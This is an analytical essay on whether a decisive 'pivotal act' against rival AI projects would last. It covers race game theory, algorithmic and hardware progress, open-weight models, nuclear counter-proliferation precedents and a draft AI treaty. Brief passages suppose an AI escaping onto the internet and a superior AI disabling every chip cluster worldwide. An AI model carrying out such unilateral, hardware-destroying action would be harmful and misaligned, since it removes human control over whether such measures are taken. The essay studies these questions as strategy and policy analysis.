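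Some people expect this kind of fear even if nobody announces a plan. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being "permanently left behind". He concluded that any early agreement on restraint would be extremely unstable.

*Claim*, a forum post about credible plans for a pivotal act, uses a simple game to show how the prospect of control can make a race worse. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or refrain. If both refrain, each gets 0. Racing may cause a catastrophe, in which case each gets −1. Each would rather build the first safe AI than have the other build it.

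The post compares two versions of the game. In the first, the developer that succeeds immediately gains control over all other AI development and stops its rival, so the world takes the risk only once even if both race. In the second, the successful developer gains no such control, so the world takes the risk twice if both race.

As an illustration, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 60%, that a developer's own success is worth 1 to it, and that the other's success is worth 0.8. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so success is worth 0.9 on average. A developer can then expect the following:

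| Choices | Success brings control | Success brings no control |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| It refrains while the other races | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Both race | −0.24 | −0.70 |

Without control, a developer does better to refrain whatever the other does, so neither races. With control, refraining is still best if the other refrains, but a developer who expects the other to race does better to join in (−0.24 against −0.28). The world is going to run the risk anyway, and joining gives an even chance of being the winner. This is true at any level of risk and however little the two kinds of success differ in value. Without control, joining a race pays only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 5%. (The general threshold is half the difference between the two values, divided by one plus their average.)

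The post also claims that mutual restraint can never survive small mistakes when success brings control, which seems to be wrong. In the example above, a developer should refrain unless it thinks the other is more than 83% likely to race. If it expected to suffer under the other's control, and valued the other's success at −0.5 instead of 0.8, that threshold would fall to 40%. This supports Critch's point, since a developer has good reason to fear the success of a rival that plans to destroy its hardware.

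The game leaves out a lot, including the extra danger of a hurried project, which is a large part of what people fear about races. If both developers race, the control gained from a decisive act lowers the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 60%, but it also makes racing more tempting. Whether a credible plan for such an act does more harm than good therefore depends on whether the race would have happened without the plan.

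Defenders of a decisive act think it would have. They also reply to Critch that public action may come too late. If only a few actors have AGI for three months to two years, governments would have to recognize the danger, agree on rules and start enforcing them worldwide within that time. Yudkowsky also sees nobody in government who would understand why drastic action was necessary.

Critch's plan could start before AGI, with demonstrations of earlier systems, but weaker systems are less alarming. One commenter on his essay pointed out that a shock such as COVID-19 changes what politicians care about without making them more competent. People who have already met the officials and prepared plans are best placed to use such a moment.

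A private act would also involve politics. Yudkowsky said he could not see the owners or governments of any big AI lab knowingly going along with one. He found it easier to imagine a lab's leader forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore. Another participant objected that larger governments would be very tempted to take the AI from a small state, which would already be under great pressure for having destroyed so much of other people's property.

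Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI escaped onto the internet or a reckless state was building one unsafely, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves. If public authorities had this capability in advance, they might be able to act within months, which would answer much of the complaint that they would act too late. But they would have to build it, and agree on who could order its use, before most people were convinced it was needed.

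## How rivals could return: knowledge, chips and new actors

The case for expecting only a postponement is the same whether a lab or a government carries out the act. The knowledge of how to build dangerous AI would survive and keep improving. Chips would become available again, and computing power would become cheaper. These changes would allow attempts by people who could not have afforded them before. If this is right, the number of potential rivals grows every year, and each needs fewer resources.

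### Methods that need less computing power

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same ability with less training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022. If methods improve threefold a year, training it would take about 1,000 in 2024.

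A newer model can outperform an older one with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used a fifth as much for a model it released in December 2025. DeepSeek's model scored far higher on Epoch AI's index of ability (146 against 126).

It is hard to say how fast this happens on average. The most widely cited figure, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 statistical study of language models from 2012 to 2023. That figure covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

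Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many models on one scale of ability. They assumed that a model's ability equals k × log(compute) + b, where b is the quality of its methods. They estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, then used it to calculate b for every other model. Algorithmic progress is the growth of b over time. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k comes from only three model families, and the yearly factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50 depending on which family is used.

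*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) uses a more direct method. For each of twelve levels of ability, Scher found the least compute that had been used to reach it and measured how fast that record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. One level gave only twofold and another nearly 30,000-fold, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic added that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The critic's own forecast for the next year implied about 13-fold, which is not far from Scher's estimate.

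Scher measured catch-up, meaning how soon others can cheaply match an ability someone has already reached. This is the rate that matters for returning rivals. It may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is possible and can train their models on the output of better ones, a technique called distillation. In an early demonstration, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

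Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the range of training estimates at 3 to 60. Even threefold a year would cut the compute a rival needs by more than 99% within five years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of using models, rather than training them, to reach a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold of that.

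### Whether progress would continue after an act

All these rates come from years when developers used more compute every year and published much of their research. A decisive act could end both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think progress would then be much slower.

An earlier study found that AI training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the source of that gain, researchers trained small models and removed improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Even after adding other studies' results for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

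They attribute the rest to a few improvements that are worth more at larger scale. The main one is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It needed 8 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the large models of 2023, the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data made up 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was therefore these two improvements becoming more valuable as developers built bigger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gain would have been much smaller without growing compute. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, later estimated that progress at fixed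 data and model size was only about 1.6-fold a year.

The extrapolation is long, from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to models of 10^23 FLOP. Ho also points out that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is the likelier explanation. If so, a shortage of chips would be less likely to stop progress, because people could keep improving data with modest hardware, and existing data sets would survive as files.

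A shortage of chips would not stop people from finding new methods either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. Barnett used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how much computation its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. Training GPT-4 took half a million times as much. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, though testing them could still take a lot of hardware.

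Barnett then checked how many of these experiments would have been possible under various compute limits. If nobody had been allowed more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. A limit of eight H100s gave the same result. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

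The method probably somewhat understates the effect of such limits. It counts every innovation equally, leaves out failed experiments and closed labs' unpublished work, and mostly ignores the later work of confirming that an idea holds up in large models. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would use it more carefully or run their machines for longer. The compute needed for a typical innovation is growing about 2.5-fold a year. On present trends, half of the innovations in 2028 would need more than about 1,000 H100s, so even a looser limit would start to constrain research.

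The Transformer shows how the two studies fit together. Inventing it took little compute, so a tight limit might not have prevented the discovery, but its inventors could not have seen its full value without larger models. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher's remark that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Under a lasting shortage of chips, researchers would probably accumulate ideas faster than they could test them at large scale. A rival that later obtained a large cluster could test them then, so some progress would be delayed rather than lost.

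A shortage of people might be a tighter limit. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Much of what they know is also unwritten. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe large-scale training as a feat of engineering. They write that OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4, and that such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies.

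Much of this skill would probably die out if nobody trained a large model for thirty years, but it is unlikely to disappear in five, because most of the same people would still be working with computers. Meta and DeepSeek have also described in detail how they trained their models. Existing AI systems can write code and explain methods, so some of the skill would survive in them. Barnett warns that if AI can do AI research by itself, restricting human researchers will achieve far less.

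### Models that nobody can take back

A rival with a copy of a trained model would not have to start from the beginning. The weights of the best open models, the numbers that make up each model, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions.

A government could order a company to delete a dangerous model and watch it do so, but could not be sure that no other copy existed. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He considers tamper-proof records of the training, but these might not help, because someone with access to the hardware could extract the weights indirectly, for instance by measuring the physical signals that chips give off. The developer is best placed to do this, and is also the party that other governments would most want to check.

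A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a copy runs on a handful. A decisive act therefore has to shut down only large sites if it comes before anyone has trained a dangerous model, but after that any small cluster with a stolen copy is a potential danger.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

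Other measurements give a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay in cyber abilities at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a delay of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. Doubling Raschka's figure would give about six months. Labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is larger still.

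If open developers kept up their present pace, anyone could download a model as capable as the first dangerous one roughly three to seven months after it appeared, or perhaps a year if the public tests are misleading. That is in the lower half of Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years. A decisive act would probably have to come before such a model was released, because a later one could destroy hardware but could not retrieve the files people had downloaded.

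Catch-up time, which is how long a rival needs after an act to reach the level at which the leader stopped, may be longer than the delay with which open models now follow the leading ones. Open developers have had chips, and they have been following companies that sell access to their best models, which lets others study the models and train on their output. After an act, rivals might have neither chips nor this access, and would have to make the last few months' worth of progress on their own. Open developers might also stop publishing before their models became dangerous, either by choice or because governments ordered them to.

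### Cheaper, hidden and scattered chips

Hardware improves more slowly than methods. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Computing power per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. At 49% a year, the same money buys about seven times as much computing power after five years, compared with just under four times as much at an older estimate of 30% a year.

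For now, AI chips are easier to restrict because a few factories and suppliers dominate the supply. Barnett thinks a new way of making them without huge factories is unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. The estimates of rebuilding time suggest that a country trying to copy the existing industry would also need many years. New chip producers are therefore the weakest reason to expect rivals to return quickly, at least for the first decade.

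Chips already sold are harder to control. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers, but the total is now so big that a tiny share of it is enough for a dangerous project. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If enforcers found 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 200,000, twice Barnett's upper figure for training a leading model.

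Smuggling adds to the missing share because smuggled chips leave no proper records. Barnett cites a March 2026 CNN report that a technology company's co-founder faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips to China. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, that would be more than 60,000 chips. Chips also spread legally. Barnett cites a Reuters report that the United States cleared sales of an advanced Nvidia chip to ten Chinese companies in May 2026. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and they may be unwilling to let foreigners count the chips in their military data centers.

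In the past, a rival with enough hidden chips would also have needed to put them in one place, because chips in ordinary training exchange results constantly and need very fast connections to do so. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while and then share a summary of its results, so an ordinary internet link may be enough. Google DeepMind and others have published such methods, and in 2026 a smaller group described training a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) over the internet, among participants who did not have to trust one another.

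Splitting a training run across many sites makes it easier to hide, but the run still needs at least as much computation in total. A run that needs 100,000 chips would require 12,500 sites with eight chips each, and it is hard to imagine anyone keeping that secret. If better methods cut the requirement a hundredfold, 125 such sites would be enough. Enforcers could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but that would be more intrusive. Distributed training is therefore a modest threat that becomes serious once algorithmic progress has made the run small.

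### Who could afford it

Pilz and colleagues combine methods and hardware into one quantity, compute efficiency, meaning the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training. In their notation, an investment i buys a compute budget f_h(i), where f_h depends on the price of hardware, and that budget yields performance f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a depends on the quality of algorithms. As both functions improve, two things happen:

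- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given amount of money buys more performance, so everyone who keeps spending gets further.

Past prices illustrate the access effect. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

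The performance effect explains why the biggest spenders usually stay ahead. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A large investor builds such a model first. After further gains in efficiency, a company with a moderate budget can build one, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the large investor has something much better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the few largest investors can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". The leaders could also use their better models for defense, for instance to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

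This is a reasonable objection to the idea that more actors must mean more danger, but it holds only where defense is possible. Pilz and colleagues doubt that defense is possible in some fields, such as biotechnology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a biological agent designed by a weaker one. If Yudkowsky is right that one sufficiently powerful unaligned system would kill everyone, a better system helps only if it can stop the weaker one from being built or released.

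A decisive act also upsets the balance between the two effects. If the leader stops at a certain level, it no longer benefits from the performance effect, while the access effect keeps lowering the cost of reaching that level. Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern for tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where smaller developers catch up because the leaders can't improve any further. The enforcers could preserve their lead by continuing to develop AI while forbidding others to do so, but they would then take on the risks of more powerful systems themselves.

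Suppose training a dangerous model costs $1 billion in computing on the day of the act. If better methods cut the required compute by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln(100)/ln(g) years. Including cheaper chips means multiplying g by 1.49, Epoch AI's figure for hardware. The table shows how quickly more rivals could afford to train such a model under the main estimates of g, with Gundlach's 1.6 as a low case.

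| Yearly improvement in methods | Compute falls hundredfold | Cost reaches $100 million | Cost reaches $10 million | Cost reaches $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 2.7 years | 5.3 years | 10.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |

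At $1 billion, the possible rivals are the largest technology companies and a limited number of governments. At $100 million, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost, most governments and many large companies could pay. At $10 million, the list includes start-ups, big universities and wealthy criminal groups, and at $100,000 it includes a great many private individuals. Salaries, data and failed attempts would add to these costs, so the real dates would be later. The 60-fold row is hard to believe beyond a year or two, since it implies that methods become 3,600 times more efficient in two years. But even the slow case reaches $10 million in a little over five years.

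### What an act would change in this calculation

The table assumes that research and chip production continue as they do now. A decisive act would disrupt both, and the time it gained would depend on which inputs it changed and for how long.

If someone destroyed the world's AI chips once, rivals would resume with better methods than they had before, because methods would keep improving during the 9 to 18 months needed to replace the chips. If methods improved tenfold a year, the new chips would accomplish 6 to 30 times as much as the originals. The gain would probably be much smaller, since researchers would have hardly any hardware for experiments. At 1.6-fold a year, the new chips would accomplish 1.4 to 2 times as much.

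Destroying the factories would stop chips from getting cheaper for several years, and scarcity would push prices up. If computing became ten times as expensive and stayed that way, algorithms that became ten times as efficient each year would make up for the increase in one year. At threefold a year it would take about two years, and at 1.6-fold nearly five. A large rise in chip prices therefore gains a useful amount of time only if algorithmic progress is slow.

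An act that also slowed research would delay rivals much longer. If chips stopped getting cheaper and methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, the cost would take almost ten years to fall from $1 billion to $10 million, compared with less than two if methods improved tenfold a year and chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate. But half of the innovations on Barnett's list could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer, so keeping research that slow would mean restricting what people do with quite small machines. A single strike cannot do that, because anyone who kept or later obtained a small machine could resume the work.

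## What happened when states tried to stop nuclear rivals

Nobody has yet carried out a decisive act against AI projects, so any estimate of how long its effects would last relies on trends and guesswork. Writers on AI strategy often use nuclear weapons as evidence because states have repeatedly tried to stop rivals from building them.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. This put it in roughly the position that supporters of a decisive act want for the first group with a powerful AI. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period for lessons about technologies such as AI. They recount that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August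 1949, four years after the first American test.

The United States destroyed nothing in those years, but it kept its manufacturing methods secret and tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Much of the public believed there was a single "atomic secret" that had to be kept from the Soviets. Scientists replied that the basic physics was already public and that building a bomb mainly took expertise, industry and money. The government published a primer on the bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the British team, passed information from inside the project to the Soviets. The bombing of Japan also gave other countries a stronger motive to build a bomb. Afterwards, the Soviet Union sped up its bomb project and Britain restarted its own.

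American officials also considered giving up the nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium production and run every nuclear activity with military uses. The group thought inspections alone would not be enough. It also wanted the authority's plants spread among many countries, so that no state would be helpless if the arrangement collapsed.

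Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN in June. The Baruch Plan promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. If the plan had worked, it would have ended the arms race by enforcement, with a permanent authority keeping every country from building bombs.

The two sides could not agree on who should make the first concession. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would have handed over its bombs only at the end. The Soviet counterproposal required all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months and left the punishment of violations to each country's own laws. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union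 and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in effect ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, and Stalin was set on having his own nuclear weapon.

Others wanted to use force while the monopoly lasted. Several generals and newspaper columnists called for preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten it. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no attack came:

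- The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.
- Its planners knew too little about Soviet atomic sites to choose targets.
- The Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe in response.
- The American public was tired of war.

Many officials also saw no need to hurry. Planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry compared with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Some policymakers even opposed a program to detect Soviet tests. Public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

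The United States never attacked, so this case does not show how long the effects of an attack would have lasted. It shows how quickly a lead protected by secrecy can run out, and that a leader may overestimate its lead and wait too long to use it. A supporter of a decisive act could argue from this for acting early, but the first group with a powerful AI might well hesitate for the same reasons the United States did.

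Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, with only partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That is plausible, but partial enforcement has not stopped several more countries from building bombs, so it would be enough for AI only if the world could survive a few failures.

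### Iraq's reactor

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq described it as a research reactor, but Israel believed it served a secret weapons program. The attack achieved its immediate aim. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that it could count as a strategic failure when judged by Israel's security over a longer period.

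Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* found that the attack on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons program before the attack and started one because of it. Without the reactor, however, Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The new program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

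The strike redirected Iraq's nuclear effort but did not end it. Whether Israel gained time depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. Defenders of the strike can argue that Saddam Hussein would have wanted a bomb sooner or later, and that he could have built one faster with a working reactor. In that case, a delay of ten years or more was valuable. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried. If they are right, the strike led Iraq to replace a visible site that depended on foreign fuel with a hidden program that did not. The Iraqi sources support the critics' view of Iraq's motives and the defenders' view of its means.

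Stopping the new program took much more. Inspectors dismantled it only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it mistakenly believed the program had restarted. Those who try to prevent a hidden project can therefore make serious errors, either by missing a real project or by acting against one that doesn't exist.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. But Syria is not known to have built another reactor after Israel destroyed one there in 2007.

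### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear program was much larger than Iraq's and partly deep underground. On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing it and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. Nine days later, the United States bombed the three main sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports an estimate that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

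The enriched uranium probably survived. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to 90%. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep for even the largest American conventional bomb to reach, so the United States aimed at the entrances. The Arms Control Association thinks some centrifuges probably survived as well, because Iran had been able to make more than it installed.

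Within weeks, officials gave very different estimates of the delay, which Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, brings together:

| Source of the estimate | What was delayed | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | The nuclear program | "Maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Some renewed enrichment | "Matter of months" |
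| Pentagon | The nuclear program | One to two years |
| US Director of National Intelligence | Rebuilding the three sites | "Years" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | The ability to build nuclear weapons | "Many years" |

Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country could resume a little enrichment within months and still need years to rebuild its main plants. Politics also contributed to the disagreement. The White House dismissed contrary suggestions as fake news in the headline of *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025).

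The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, this time mainly targeting its conventional forces. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that American agencies had estimated after the 2025 strikes that Iran would need a year to build a weapon, and that the new fighting did not change that estimate.

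Others are more positive about the attacks. In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, Ben-Yishai (2026) estimates that they delayed the program by three to five years, though he too notes that the uranium remains. David Albright, who has studied the program for many years, called the campaign "very successful" from a technical point of view (Iran International, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*, 2026). Iran lost most of its enrichment industry but seems to have kept the uranium it had spent years enriching.

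The attacks also left the rest of the world knowing much less about the program. The IAEA had verified nearly all of the 60% uranium before June 2025. It stopped inspections when the bombing began, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The two sides agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran canceled the agreement in November. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran did not let inspectors in to check. By June the agency could not say where the uranium was, how much there was, or whether Iran was still enriching it.

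Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on June 12, 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on June 13, the day the bombing started. The agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

States are still trying to prevent an Iranian bomb. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that a US-Iranian memorandum in June 2026 called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, but FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) predicted that China and Russia would oppose new penalties. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb another site, Pickaxe Mountain.

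In November the United States and Iran were quietly negotiating to avoid another major round of fighting, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). The uranium was still unaccounted for, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power plant. The strikes interrupted large-scale enrichment at the known plants, but without inspections outsiders cannot tell whether Iran has suspended its effort or moved it elsewhere.

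The 2015 nuclear deal had dealt with the uranium more effectively. Bunn (2026), in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, recalls that Iran sent enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections far beyond the usual ones. But Trump withdrew from the deal in his first term, and Iran then enriched uranium to much higher levels and abandoned the extra inspections. Like the bombing, the deal held Iran back only as long as governments kept up the effort.

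### How far the analogy holds

Large data centers and chip factories resemble reactors and enrichment plants in being expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. The analogy is weaker for what would survive the loss of those facilities. People can freely copy published methods and trained models, but Iran cannot copy its enriched uranium, and diluting it would undo most of the work of enriching it.

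A hidden reserve of chips would also become more useful over time, because better methods keep reducing the number needed to train a given model. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. These differences suggest that AI rivals would return faster than nuclear ones.

Two other differences suggest that competition would return more slowly in AI. Training a large model is harder to hide than uranium, which can sit in a tunnel unnoticed for years, because training takes many chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks or months. This helps enforcers as long as dangerous models still need large training runs. Iraq and Iran could also buy equipment from an intact industry abroad, while an act that destroyed chips and factories everywhere would leave AI rivals with no such suppliers.

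Zaidi and Dafoe argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments owned early nuclear technology, which had little proven economic value, while private companies develop most AI and much of the economy already uses it. Controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupted relatively little industry, and outsiders could detect a bomb test. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so rivals would have a lasting reason to try again.

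People also find the danger of AI harder to picture. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas the case for an AI catastrophe still rests largely on theory. This makes an agreement less likely, but that could change if governments came to believe in the danger. A Soviet bomb threatened mainly the Soviet Union's enemies, while an unaligned superintelligence might also kill the people who built it. A government that expected this would have a much better reason to accept limits than Stalin had.

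Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and many people regard the effort to limit their spread as a partial success because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. On Yudkowsky's view, the standard for unaligned AI has to be stricter, because it would be a disaster even if only nine countries had it.

The best reason to expect more from a decisive act is that a group with far superior AI might have means that no state has had. In 1947 the United States could not find its targets and could not attack without starting a major war. A sufficiently advanced AI might find every large cluster of chips and disable them all at once without killing anyone. That would remove most of the military obstacles Zaidi and Dafoe list.

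Iran shows why greater power might not be enough. The attackers had far stronger forces and knew the main sites well, partly because inspectors had visited them for years, but they did not destroy the uranium and have been unable to locate all of it. A superior AI would have to be much better than they were at finding what rivals had hidden, and would have to keep looking.

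## What keeping rivals out would require year after year

Researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out what such continuing work would involve in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft relies on governments coming to fear superintelligence and agreeing to stop work on it until it is safe to go on, rather than on a decisive act. A group that had carried out a decisive act would face many of the same tasks, so the draft is a useful guide to the enforcement burden, meaning the continuing cost, intrusion and risk of error of keeping rivals from building dangerous AI.

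The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think a partial halt would soon fail. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years.

### The draft treaty, step by step

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the training code and data for review and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025,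 but could not train them further in runs above 10^23 FLOP. The limits are low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), move it to a declared facility if necessary, and register it. It would then update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them.

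The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the two main limits, and when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered those clusters.

| Size of cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
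| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
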